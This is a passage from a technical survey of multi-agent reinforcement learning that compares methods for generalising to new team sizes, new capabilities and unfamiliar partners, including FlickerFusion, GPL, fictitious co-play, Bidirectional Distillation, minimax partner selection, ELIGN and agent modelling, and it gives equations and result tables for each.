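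FINE beat voting on 9 of the 12 tests. Its biggest lead was with 10 predators and 12 prey after equal-numbers training, when FINE won 73.5% of episodes and voting won 53.2%. After the other training, FINE won 62.5% on the same test and voting won 62.3%.

The reasoning behind the index is less convincing than these results. At the first step, every network's index is 1. For later steps, Zhang and colleagues assume that a network's starting estimate equals the rewards received so far plus its discounted current estimate. But an agent's rewards are the same whichever network evaluates them. If the assumption held for every network, then once the agent had earned any reward, the network with the highest starting estimate would win at every step, which would favour overestimation. The index presumably works because real estimates don't fit the assumption.

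One variant avoids the choice by having the agents pool their gradients, which gives them identical networks. It learned the task perfectly with four predators and two prey, but its results varied widely when the numbers changed. With 10 predators and 12 prey, it won 60.5% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Matiisen and colleagues' shared networks for navigation were similarly unstable from run to run.

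### Agents that arrive during an episode

Koh and colleagues studied a harder case, in which agents and objects enter during an episode. They extended MPE into MPEv2, a suite of six environments that is unrelated to the maintained package MPE2. Spread, Adversary and Tag adapt existing tasks, though in Tag the learning agents are the ones being chased. In the three new environments, agents guard moving targets (Guard), keep away from pursuers (Repel) or hunt fleeing opponents (Hunt).

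In most of the environments, training episodes start with one to three agents and one to three opponents or landmarks, and one more of each enters later. Test episodes start with five of each. In the first benchmark for each environment, more agents then join, usually one or two. In the second, opponents or landmarks join instead. All 12 benchmarks use numbers that never occurred in training. Because every test also starts with a larger group, we can't tell from the results how much of the effect comes from group size and how much from arrivals.

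MPEv2 tests new numbers of agents but not new policies. The agents' policies all come from the same training run, and moving opponents follow the same hand-written rules in training and testing.

In one example, an attention-based version of QMIX earned much lower rewards when the number of agents changed, and its results varied more between random seeds. Koh and colleagues report the same pattern across environments and methods. Methods designed for changing teams were not reliably better. For example, in Tag with extra agents, the attention-based QMIX scored −14.4, while UPDeT scored −129.5 and ODIS, which learns reusable coordination skills from recorded play, scored −1,992.0.

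FlickerFusion handles extra entities by hiding some of them from each agent. If a policy was trained with at most four pursuers and now faces six, each agent ignores two at random, so its network receives only four. Each agent chooses again at every step, so a given pursuer is hidden from it one third of the time and has a 1 in 243 chance of staying hidden for five steps in a row. The chance that five agents all ignore that pursuer at the same step is also 1 in 243. Because the policy has memory, it can combine these partial views over time. The algorithm also hides random entities during training so that the network learns to act when some entities are missing.

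The table gives average rewards over five seeds on three of the environments, with and without FlickerFusion. Higher is better. "Plain" means a network without attention.

| Test | Plain QMIX | Plain QMIX with FlickerFusion | Attention QMIX | Attention QMIX with FlickerFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, agents join | −209.1 | −183.7 | −190.1 | −198.4 |
| Spread, landmarks join | −242.8 | −209.0 | −251.5 | −230.1 |
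| Repel, agents join | 380.0 | 906.1 | 719.0 | 845.6 |
| Repel, pursuers join | 883.7 | 1,189.0 | 927.4 | 1,070.2 |
| Tag, agents join | −41.6 | −18.8 | −14.4 | −2.1 |
| Tag, pursuers join | −62.5 | −33.7 | −26.6 | −9.4 |

Across all 12 benchmarks, FlickerFusion improved the underlying network's performance in 22 of 24 comparisons. One of its two versions, which use a plain network and an attention network, ranked first on 10 benchmarks. The plain version was the better of the two on eight of those ten, so attention may be unnecessary if the policy never has to process more entities than it did in training. FlickerFusion increased training time by 4.1% for the plain network and 9.1% for the attention network.

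The number of hidden entities affects scores, particularly for the plain network. In Tag with extra agents, the plain network scored −18.8 when Koh and colleagues hid exactly the surplus entities and −204.9 when they hid a random number. The attention network's score fell from −2.1 to −6.0 with the same change.

In Adversary, Meta DotProd, a general method for adapting to new data, ranked first on both benchmarks, ahead of FlickerFusion. But it scored −12,538.6 in Repel with extra agents, so its success in Adversary is a poor reason to choose it. Zhang and colleagues object that hiding entities, as FlickerFusion does, can hurt performance if every entity matters. Hiding entities also keeps each agent acting as if it were in a small team, so FlickerFusion probably can't produce tactics that only a large team needs.

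### Growing the team during training

An older approach trains agents at the larger size, but works up to it gradually. In *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) started with a few MADDPG agents whose policies and critics both used attention. They trained these agents, doubled the team by copying each one, and trained again, repeating this until the team reached the target size. Each copy starts out identical to its original but learns separately, so the two can take on different roles.

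Long and colleagues noticed that the agents that do best in a small team may not adapt best to a larger one, so they kept several sets of agents and selected among them at each stage. K sets for each role can be paired in K(K+1)/2 ways to form a double-sized set, counting a set paired with itself. Three sets of predators and three of prey give six combinations per role and 36 possible games. The algorithm samples some of these games, trains the agents further in each, and keeps the sets that adapt best.

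This curriculum beat other versions of MADDPG by a large margin in a food-collection task, a team battle and a survival game resembling predator-prey. The agents train at every team size, including the final one, so these results don't measure zero-shot performance. They do suggest that scores in small teams poorly predict which agents will do well in a bigger team. Combining separate sets of agents also gives them some practice with partners they hadn't trained with.

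### One learner in an open team

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) proposes graph-based policy learning (GPL) for open ad hoc teamwork, in which an algorithm controls only one agent and that agent's teammates join and leave.

GPL has three parts. The first is a recurrent network that summarises each teammate's behaviour so far as a vector, called its type. The second is a graph neural network that uses these vectors to predict what each teammate will do next. The third estimates the learner's return for any combination of actions by adding up contributions from individual agents and from pairs:

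$$Q(a) = \sum_{j} Q_j(a_j) + \sum_{j \neq k} Q_{jk}(a_j, a_k).$$

The learner doesn't know its teammates' next actions, so it averages this value over the actions it predicts for them and picks its own action with the highest average. The sum keeps the calculation manageable because five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions, but the formula needs only 25 individual values and 250 values for pairs. When a teammate leaves, the sum no longer includes its terms.

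Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in two grid games (a foraging task and a hunting task called Wolfpack) and in FortAttack, where defenders shoot attackers in a continuous arena. The grid games had at most three agents in training and five in testing, and FortAttack had at most six in training and ten in testing. The table gives average returns under the testing limits.

| Learner | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
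|---|---|---|---|
| GPL (Q-learning version) | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| Graph network with action predictions | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network alone | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Padded network | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| MADDPG | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |

The Wolfpack results are the clearest evidence that a network can accept a varying number of teammates and still perform poorly. A capture takes at least two hunters, and a learner that reaches the prey alone loses points. The graph network could accept any number of teammates, but it scored less than half as much as the padded network. It scored much higher when it also predicted its teammates' actions, and highest when GPL also estimated how those actions affected the learner's return.

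In FortAttack, GPL could also learn from watching its teammates. It uses the same network to evaluate every pair of agents, so when a teammate shoots an attacker and the learner benefits, GPL also raises its estimate of the value of the learner doing the same. During training, the value GPL assigned to a defender shooting an attacker within range correlated with the learner's return (correlation of 0.85).

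The comparison with MADDPG is less informative because MADDPG agents had trained only with one another, so in testing they faced unfamiliar policies as well as a larger team. GPL did not control its teammates, but it had trained with the same range of teammate types that it met in testing.

Rahman and colleagues did include teammates absent from training in a second set of experiments, where the learner sees only part of the environment. They compared several ways to estimate what the learner can't see. Autoencoders generalised best, both to new team sizes and to new teammates. They compress past observations into a vector, from which another network reconstructs the teammates' presence, positions and actions. A method that tracks many guesses at once was better at detecting teammates outside the learner's view, but it earned lower returns because it estimated the rest of the state and the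 teammates' actions less accurately.

### Teams with new mixes of abilities

A team can also change while its size stays the same, for example if a slow predator replaces a fast one. Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, derived limits on how much such a change can matter. They describe agent i by a capability vector $c_i$, whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, and by a weight $a_i$ for its influence on the team's rewards and on what happens next. The weights also sum to 1. Their main assumption is that rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on the weighted capabilities. If $V^*$ is the best return a team can achieve, then for two teams x and y,

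$$|V^*_x - V^*_y| \le \frac{s_{\max} + \gamma d V_{\text{mid}}}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\,\Psi,$$

$$\Psi = \Big\lVert \sum_i a_i^x (c_i^x - c_i^y) \Big\rVert_\infty + \Big\lVert \sum_i (a_i^x - a_i^y)\, c_i^y \Big\rVert_\infty .$$

Here $d$ is the number of capabilities, $s_{\max}$ is the largest sum of the capabilities' reward components in any state, $V_{\text{mid}}$ is half of team y's highest possible value, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry. The first part of Ψ measures the change in abilities, and the second measures the change in influence. If team x uses team y's best policy, it loses at most twice the right-hand side compared with using its own best policy.

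In one example, three predators have equal influence and two capabilities, chasing and blocking. Two are pure chasers, (1, 0), and one is a pure blocker, (0, 1). Replacing a chaser with another blocker gives Ψ = 1/3. Replacing the same chaser with a slightly different one, (0.9, 0.1), gives Ψ = 1/30, so the possible loss is ten times smaller.

However, the absolute numbers can be useless. Suppose γ is 0.95, each capability contributes at most 1 per step, and the best possible return is 20. Then $s_{\max}$ is 2, $V_{\text{mid}}$ is 10, and the fraction in front of Ψ is about 442. The limit on a reused policy's loss is about 295 with the new blocker and 29 with the slightly different chaser, both more than the best possible return. In Mahajan and colleagues' own fruit-gathering game, the limit for reused policies was much closer to the measured loss.

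The linear assumption also leaves out crowding. According to a related result for larger teams, adding an agent whose capabilities match the team's weighted average doesn't change the best possible return. But in a particle world, a fourth predator could cut off an escape route or get in the others' way. The theory doesn't cover clashing conventions either, because it assumes that the whole team follows one joint policy. In the two-landmark game, agents from different runs have the same capabilities, so Ψ is 0, yet a mixed pair scores 0 instead of 1.

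Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when told their teammates' capabilities. In a grid version of predator-prey, some predators did more damage than others, and they could catch a prey only if their combined damage was high enough. The information improved scores when familiar kinds of predator appeared in new combinations. When the test teams also included new kinds of predator, agents without the information did slightly better than agents with it. The agents had apparently learned what particular capability values meant but not how to interpret new ones. In StarCraft, the information did not help consistently.

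More recent results also suggest that policies adapt less well to new abilities than to new surroundings. In the battle simulator of *TABX* (2026), MAPPO policies trained with methods that automatically select training scenarios performed well on new zone layouts but did significantly worse when the units' specifications changed.

### Training on many team sizes

More varied training data is an alternative to a specialised architecture. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) studies this with offline training, in which a model learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. The tasks were foraging, warehouse, path-connection and combat, with different numbers of agents. The models pad the input, but they also shuffle active and absent agents among the available places at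 each update, which should prevent weights from going untrained.

Training on several tasks instead of one improved performance on new tasks by a factor of 3.2 on average, ranging from 1.3 in foraging to 5.4 in the warehouse. The new tasks often differed in layout or difficulty as well as team size, so the gain isn't due to varied team sizes alone. A single model also chooses all the agents' actions in sequence, so no teammate is unfamiliar.

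Hidaoui and colleagues' theory resembles Mahajan and colleagues', but it considers the distance to the nearest training task:

$$\text{loss on a new task} \le \varepsilon + 2L \min_i d(z_i, z_{\text{new}}),$$

where ε is the largest loss on any training task, d measures how much two tasks' rewards and transitions differ, and L limits how quickly a policy's return can change with that distance. Adding a training task can shrink the last term, whereas recording more episodes of the same tasks can't. The warehouse results fit this pattern, as more recordings of the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but hardly at all on new ones. Larger models did better on both, up to about 6.2 million parameters.

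## Does training with varied partners and opponents help?

If training on more tasks prepares a policy for new tasks, training with more partners should prepare it for new partners. The usual recipe has two stages. Researchers build a population of partner policies and freeze them, then train a new policy, the learner, to score well on average across the population. As Jha and colleagues write it, the learner $\pi_C$ maximises

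$$J(\pi_C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim P}\big[S(\pi_i, \pi_C)\big],$$

where P is the population and S is the expected score of a partner and the learner together. The learner becomes an approximate best response to the population as a whole, so its behaviour depends heavily on which partners the population contains.

Training with a handful of partners may not be enough. Grover and colleagues found that a speaker trained with six listeners did much worse with new ones. Researchers have tested two possible remedies in particle worlds: MADDPG's policy ensembles and ELIGN, a reward for predictable behaviour. The evidence for other methods comes from matrix games, grid worlds and cooking games.

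### When more seeds add nothing

The two-landmark game shows how a large population can fail. Suppose the learner can choose between two policies. "Always right" heads for the landmark on the right at once, so it scores 1 with a partner that goes left and 0 with a partner that goes right. "Wait and see" watches the partner's first moves and then takes the other landmark. The delay lowers its score to 0.85 with either partner. Suppose also that nine out of ten seeds happen to produce partners that go left.

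| Training population | Average for "always right" | Average for "wait and see" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds, 9 going left | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 100 seeds, 90 going left | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 chosen partners, 1 going left | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The learner does best by always going right with either 10 or 100 seeds, because the mix of conventions is the same. It then scores 0 with a stranger that goes right. Two partners are enough to teach the flexible policy if they follow different conventions.

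It therefore helps to measure a population's variety directly instead of counting its members. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) introduced a measure called expected action variation, which estimates how differently the members of a population act in the same situation. In the example, two randomly drawn partners would pick different landmarks 20% of the time with 10 seeds, 18% of the time with 100 seeds, and every time with the two chosen partners. In the paper's experiments, the size of the population and the variety of its members' training settings both affected this measure. Training with a more varied population improved performance in some games but not in others, and none of the games was a particle world.

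The result may be mixed partly because some differences in action don't matter to a teammate. Two partners that take different routes to the left landmark would raise the measure, but the learner should go to the right one with both.

### MADDPG's ensembles

Lowe and colleagues did not build a separate population. They gave each agent K sub-policies and picked one of them at random for each episode, so every agent trained against opponents whose behaviour could change from one episode to the next. Agent i maximises its average return over its sub-policies:

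$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_i\big(\mu_i^{(k)},\, \mu_{-i}\big),$$

where $J_i$ is the agent's expected return, $\mu_i^{(k)}$ is its k-th sub-policy and $\mu_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies, which also vary from episode to episode. Each sub-policy learns only from the episodes in which it acted. The main aim was to stop agents from overfitting to one competitor.

The researchers used two sub-policies in predator-prey and three in keep-away. They also list three for cooperative navigation but report results for physical deception instead, so there is no ensemble score for a purely cooperative task. The table shows the average number of frames the adversary spent on the target in keep-away and physical deception, and the average number of collisions between predators and prey in predator-prey. The "adversary" in predator-prey is the prey, for which fewer collisions are better.

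| Task | Neither side has an ensemble | Only the adversary has one | Only its opponents have one | Both sides have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away | 7.94 | 8.35 | 7.74 | 8.11 |
| Physical deception | 4.25 | 5.55 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Predator-prey | 0.201 | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.17 |

Switching one side from a single policy to an ensemble improved that side's result in all 12 possible comparisons, but the gains varied widely. Prey with an ensemble collided with single-policy predators 38% less often, while in keep-away, agents with an ensemble reduced a single-policy adversary's time on the target by only 3%. Lowe and colleagues give no margins of error, and the two sides may have trained together, as they did in the contests between MADDPG and DDPG.

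These results seem to conflict with those of Matiisen and colleagues, whose ensembles succeeded slightly less often with fixed-goal partners than ordinary MADDPG agents did. But the two tests require different skills. In a contest, an agent can gain just by being hard to predict. If the prey switches between two sub-policies from episode to episode, the predators have to prepare for both, and the prey doesn't have to adapt to them. Choosing at random between sub-policies doesn't help an agent with two fixed-goal partners, because it has to work out which landmark is free and go there.

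The ensembles also gave agents much more variety in their opponents than in their teammates. To speed up learning, Lowe and colleagues made all the cooperating agents use the same sub-policy within an episode, and did the same for the adversaries. Four predators with two sub-policies each could form 16 teams, but this rule limits them to two. Ensembles can therefore make an agent a stronger competitor without teaching it to work with an unfamiliar teammate.

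### Other seeds and earlier checkpoints

Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the best-known version of the two-stage method. It trains several self-play teams from different seeds and saves each team at several points during training. The learner then trains as a best response to all the saved policies. Teams from different seeds may follow different conventions, and earlier checkpoints are less skilled partners. But an early checkpoint of a partner that goes left usually goes left too, only less skillfully, so checkpoints add more variety in skill than in convention.

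In their two-goal grid game, Jha and colleagues found that fictitious co-play coordinated with new partners better than ordinary self-play did. A learner that has trained with partners that follow each convention can learn the rule "go up if the partner goes down, and down if the partner goes up". However, the rule did not carry over to layouts with different goals and starting positions, and the learner failed there.

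*RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses past policies in a single training process. Its ranked policy memory sorts saved policies into bins by the return they earned. At the start of some episodes, the algorithm picks a random bin for each agent and then a policy from that bin. Weak and strong policies therefore mix in the same episode, even if most saved policies are about equally good. Qiu and colleagues report average improvements of up to 402% with unfamiliar agents on Melting Pot's grid games.

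A later comparison on Melting Pot was less favourable. In *Bidirectional Distillation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on five games, each with five scenarios that include unfamiliar agents. They rescaled the scores so that the worst method in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The table shows four of the methods, with scores averaged over the five scenarios in each game.

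| Game | MAPPO | Random past policies | Ranked policy memory | Bidirectional Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Cooperative mining | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Chicken | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Coins | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Both methods that reuse past policies beat plain MAPPO in pure coordination, where players must agree on a colour to collect, but both did worse than MAPPO in mining, chicken and coins. Training with old policies can evidently hurt performance if those policies don't resemble the unfamiliar players in the test. Scores are rescaled, so 1.00 means only that a method did best in this comparison, and a small difference in return can look large.

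### Pushing partners beyond past behaviour

Feng and colleagues argue that past policies prepare a learner only for behaviour that has already appeared in training. Their own method, Bidirectional Distillation, deliberately creates partners that behave differently. In every round of training, a random subset of the agents acts with a second set of policies, $\pi_\phi$, while the rest use the learning policies, $\pi_\theta$. The difference between the two sets is

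$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{o_i}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_i}(\cdot \mid o_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\phi_i}(\cdot \mid o_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they diverge. In a forward step, the algorithm changes φ to reduce this difference, so the partners imitate the learner. Five rounds later, a reverse step increases it, and the algorithm keeps alternating. Because the learner changes between these steps, the imitation lags behind it and preserves some of its past behaviour without a store of old policies.

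A reverse step can change which action a partner is most likely to take, which making the partner more random would not do. Suppose a policy gives its three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Maximum randomness would make each probability 1/3, so the first action would still be as likely as any other. A reverse step can push its probability below 1/3, making another action the most likely. In the two-landmark game, this could create a partner that goes right even if every seed and checkpoint went left.

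A partner pushed to behave too differently from the learner may become useless, so Feng and colleagues use a learning rate for reverse steps that is 100 times smaller than for forward steps. Their method had the best score in 22 of the 25 scenarios. In pure coordination, removing the reverse steps lowered its returns substantially, to about the level of ranked policy memory. This suggests that most of the gain in that game came from the new behaviour rather than from a better record of old behaviour.

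### Partners that need different responses

BRDiv (best-response diversity) aims to train partners that require different responses from a teammate. It trains a best response to each partner, scores every partner with every response, and favors partners that do well with their own best response and badly with the others'. In the two-landmark game, a partner that goes left and one that goes right fully meet this goal, since each scores 1 with its own best response and 0 with the other's. Two partners that go left by different routes would score 1 with both responses, so the second would add nothing to the set.

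L-BRDiv, a later version, turns this preference into a constraint. Each partner must score at least a fixed margin higher with its own best response than with any other response in the set. The goal is to find the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. In the two-landmark game, this set has two policies, one that goes left and one that goes right. A learner trained with partners requiring each of these has practised every response it needs, but it still has to recognise which one a new partner requires.

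Rewarding partners for scoring low with the wrong teammate creates a loophole. A partner could learn to recognise its best response, perhaps from that teammate's first moves, and deliberately play badly with anyone else. Such partners would look very diverse, but the learner would gain nothing useful from training with them. Lauffer and colleagues' rule that every partner must be a best response to some possible teammate is one way to discourage this. The experiments on BRDiv and L-BRDiv used small problems such as matrix games and grid-based foraging, so it is uncertain how well these methods work with the continuous movement of particle worlds.

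### Training for the most difficult partners

In the example with ten seeds, the population did contain a partner that went right, but it was too rare to affect what the learner did. Another approach is therefore to keep the population and change how often the learner meets each partner. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, choose these frequencies to make the task as hard as possible for the learner. Let σ be a scenario, meaning a particular group of partners together with one or more copies of the learner, and let β(σ) be its probability in training. With U(π, σ) as the average return of the learner's copies, one version of their objective is

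$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\beta}\ \sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi,\sigma).$$

The other version uses regret, the gap between the learner's return and the best return that any policy could get in the same scenario:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\beta}\ \sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\Big[\max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\sigma) - U(\pi,\sigma)\Big].$$

Training starts with all scenarios equally likely. The algorithm then repeatedly shifts probability towards the scenarios with the lowest return or the highest regret, while the learner trains on scenarios drawn with the current probabilities. With nine partners going left and one going right, a learner that always goes right would soon meet the partner going right much more often. "Wait and see" would become the better policy, with a guaranteed score of 0.85. M3DDPG also trains for the worst case, but it makes small changes to other agents' actions instead of choosing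 among whole policies.

Training on return and training on regret differ when no policy can do well with some partners. Suppose a broken partner makes every team score 0. The return version can put all its weight on this partner, which teaches the learner nothing. The regret version gives this partner no weight, because no policy could have done better with it. However, the regret version requires a separate best response for every scenario.

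Villin and colleagues tested both versions in a cooking game from Melting Pot. The background policies differed in risk aversion and concern for other players' rewards. The researchers trained a second population the same way from another seed and kept it for testing. The table shows returns with these unseen partners, averaged over three training runs and two kitchens. Each soup delivered is worth 20 points.

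| How training partners were chosen | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case by return | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Worst case by regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal probabilities | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| The learner's past policies | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Both worst-case methods nearly doubled the lowest return compared with equal probabilities, and also had higher averages. The higher averages are surprising, because one would expect training for difficult partners to reduce returns somewhat with ordinary ones. Even on the training population, the return version averaged 266.9, compared with 209.7 for equal probabilities. Training with equal probabilities optimises exactly that average, so a learner fully trained this way could not have scored lower. This learner had probably not finished learning, so at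 least some of the advantage comes from faster learning rather than greater caution. Villin and colleagues likewise suggest that changing the partners gradually acted as a curriculum.

The return version did have a drawback in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where the researchers could calculate everything exactly. It guaranteed a score of 3, the most any policy can get from an opponent that always defects. But training had come to concentrate on that opponent, and the policy never learned how to respond to cooperation. With one of the nine training opponents, it scored 9 points less than the best possible policy. The largest shortfall was 3.79 points for the regret version and 4.97 for equal probabilities.

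Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners outside the training population. Suppose the action probabilities of every new group of partners differ by less than ε in total, in any state, from those of some group in training. The lowest return with the new partners can then fall below the lowest return in training by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, T^2 \rho_{\max}}{2},$$

where T is the number of steps and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. This is too weak to help with most strangers in a particle world. In a 25-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 25, but an ε of just 0.1 already allows a loss of 31. The guarantee becomes informative only when ε is below 0.08. If a training partner always pushes left in some state and the new one always pushes right, ε is 2.

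Changing how often each partner appears in training cannot help if no partner in the population uses the missing convention. ROTATE (2025) therefore adds partners during training, alternating between improving the learner and training a new partner with which the learner has high regret. A learner that always goes right would have a regret of 1 with a partner that also goes right, so ROTATE's objective favors creating that partner even if every seed went left. Its experiments used grid-based foraging and Overcooked.

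### Varying the environment instead

Jha and colleagues' Cross-environment Cooperation uses no population at all. The learner trains only with itself, but in a different layout each time:

$$J(\pi_C) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[S(\pi_C, \pi_C, m)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a distribution of layouts. This worked almost perfectly with new partners in their two-goal grid game. They then tried it in Overcooked, using a generator that can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> solvable kitchens, and gave every method 3 billion training steps.

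On five standard kitchens, the cross-environment learner coordinated with partners from other training runs better on average than fictitious co-play did, even though only fictitious co-play had trained in those kitchens. Fictitious co-play scored 0 on 100 newly generated kitchens, as did E3T, which makes the training partner's actions partly random and learns to predict them. Further training in a single kitchen improved the cross-environment learner's coordination there but worsened it in new kitchens.

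To check that agents from different seeds had not just learned the same habit, Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained with different algorithms. They treated the choice of algorithm as a game in which each player tries to get the highest joint score. A simulated population of such players shifted towards Cross-environment Cooperation or its further-trained version.

In a study with 80 people, the cross-environment learner scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchens. Participants still rated the cross-environment learner more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suspect that keeping out of other players' way is a general habit that helps in many kitchens.

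MPE tasks already randomise positions in every episode, which limits what this approach can add. Matiisen and colleagues' navigation agents still learned to favour particular landmarks, based on the order of the landmarks in their observations. Shuffling the list of landmarks separately for each agent would be a closer equivalent of new kitchens. Agents could then no longer divide the landmarks by their place in the list, and would have more reason to use distances and each other's movements.

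### Rewarding predictable behaviour

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, leave both the partners and the environment alone and change the reward. Their idea is that an agent is easier to work with if its neighbours can anticipate what will happen next. Each agent learns a model f that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. It then receives an extra reward,

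$$r_{\text{in}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \big\lVert o'_{i\cap j} - f_{\theta_i}(o_{i\cap j}, a_i)\big\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents within agent i's view, including itself, and $o_{i\cap j}$ is the part of agent i's observation that agent j can also see. The reward is highest when the prediction is exactly right. Agent i uses its own model as a stand-in for its neighbours' models, so it needs no access to their networks. In competitive tasks, a variant reverses the sign for opponents and rewards the agent for surprising them.

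The formula is narrower than the idea behind it because the model receives the agent's action as an input. An unexpected choice of action therefore doesn't count as an error unless it has unexpected consequences, such as a collision or another agent coming into view. A team can also be predictable to its own members while following a convention that strangers don't share.

Ma and colleagues tested ELIGN in five particle-world tasks, with five seeds per method. Agents could see only 0.5 units in a world 2 units wide, and they received the main reward only when they reached a goal. In cooperative navigation with familiar teammates, the best ELIGN variant scored 155.9 (standard error 5.1), while agents without ELIGN's extra reward scored 139.1 (standard error 13.6). The researchers also started all the agents at the centre of a circle of landmarks, so that every way of dividing the landmarks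 among them required the same travel distance. In this test, the same variant scored 110.3 and agents without the extra reward scored 97.5. Both standard errors were about 10, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues tested agents with unseen teammates by combining agents from different seeds. On average, ELIGN agents did better than agents without the extra reward. An ELIGN variant did best of all methods in physical deception, keep-away and a navigation task with fast and slow agents, but not in ordinary cooperative navigation or predator-prey. ELIGN had two or three variants in each task, which gave it more chances to come first. The variant that did best with familiar teammates differed between tasks. The new teammates had trained with the same method as the agents they joined, so the test shows whether ELIGN reduces differences between seeds, but not whether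 its agents can work with a partner that never received the extra reward.

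## Can a policy infer how new teammates behave and adapt?

A predator trained with varied teammates knows several ways to hunt, but it still has to work out which one suits its current teammate, and it can judge only by how that teammate moves. An agent model turns these movements into a vector, a short list of numbers that summarises the other agents' behaviour, and the policy receives this vector along with its usual observation.

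### How an agent model learns

In the usual design, a recurrent encoder takes in agent i's own observations so far and its earlier actions, and updates a vector $e_i^t$ at every step t. Two decoder networks predict the other agents' current observations and actions from this vector alone. The policy uses the vector and the latest observation to choose an action.

Wang and colleagues use this design in POAM (policy optimisation with agent modelling), their algorithm for teams that mix controlled and uncontrolled agents. The encoder and decoders learn together by minimising

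$$L = \big\lVert f_{\text{obs}}(e_i^t) - o_{-i}^t \big\rVert^2 \;-\; \log p\big(a_{-i}^t;\, f_{\text{act}}(e_i^t)\big),$$

where $o_{-i}^t$ and $a_{-i}^t$ are the other agents' actual observations and actions, and $f_{\text{obs}}$ and $f_{\text{act}}$ are the decoders. The first term is the error in the predicted observations. The second falls as the action decoder gives more probability to the actions the teammates really took. With five possible actions, an even guess gives each a probability of 0.2 and costs 1.61 per teammate, while a correct prediction made with a probability of 0.8 costs 0.22. If teammates from different training runs act differently in the same situation, the encoder can lower this cost by storing clues about which kind of teammate is present.

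The algorithm needs the other agents' observations and actions only during training. It then discards the decoders and runs the encoder on the agent's own history. A recurrent policy without an agent model receives the same history and could, in principle, learn from the reward to make the same inferences. The decoders therefore add no information at test time, but they provide a detailed training signal at every step, which is useful when agents are rewarded only for a catch.

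In particle worlds, the action decoder is probably more useful than the observation decoder. When agents see one another's relative positions, an agent can calculate most of a teammate's observation by subtraction, whoever the teammate is, but predicting the teammate's next action requires some knowledge of its policy.

### From recorded episodes to live inference

In 2018, Grover and colleagues used an encoder that reads recorded episodes of the agent to be modelled, including that agent's own observations and actions. It converts each step into a vector and averages them, which discards the order of events. The researchers trained it in two ways. For imitation, the vector from one episode has to help a second network reproduce the same agent's actions in another episode. For identification, the encoder processes two episodes of one agent and one episode of a different agent, and minimises

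$$\big(1 + \exp(\lVert r - n\rVert - \lVert r - p\rVert)\big)^{-2},$$

where r and p are the vectors from the same agent and n is the vector from the other one. If r is equally far from both, the loss is 0.25. If r is 1 unit from p and 3 units from n, the loss falls to 0.014.

They then gave listeners' five-number vectors to speakers that had trained with six listeners in the signalling task. The table shows average rewards with those six listeners and with four new ones.

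| Information about the listener | Training listeners | New listeners |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.66 | −18.99 |
| Vector trained by imitation | −11.68 | −17.75 |
| Vector trained by identification | −11.68 | −17.68 |
| Vector trained by both | −11.77 | −17.20 |

A speaker without a vector lost 7.33 points when it was paired with new listeners, and the best vectors recovered 1.79 points, about a quarter of the loss. These figures are averages over five training runs and have no margins of error. Identification alone separated new listeners slightly better than the combined method did, but the combined method earned a higher reward, so communicating well evidently takes more than telling listeners apart.

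These speakers depended on a record of each new listener's past play. They could not have gathered this evidence themselves, because a speaker in this task sees only the goal's colour, not where the listener goes. An encoder that reads only the speaker's history therefore could not infer how the listener behaves.

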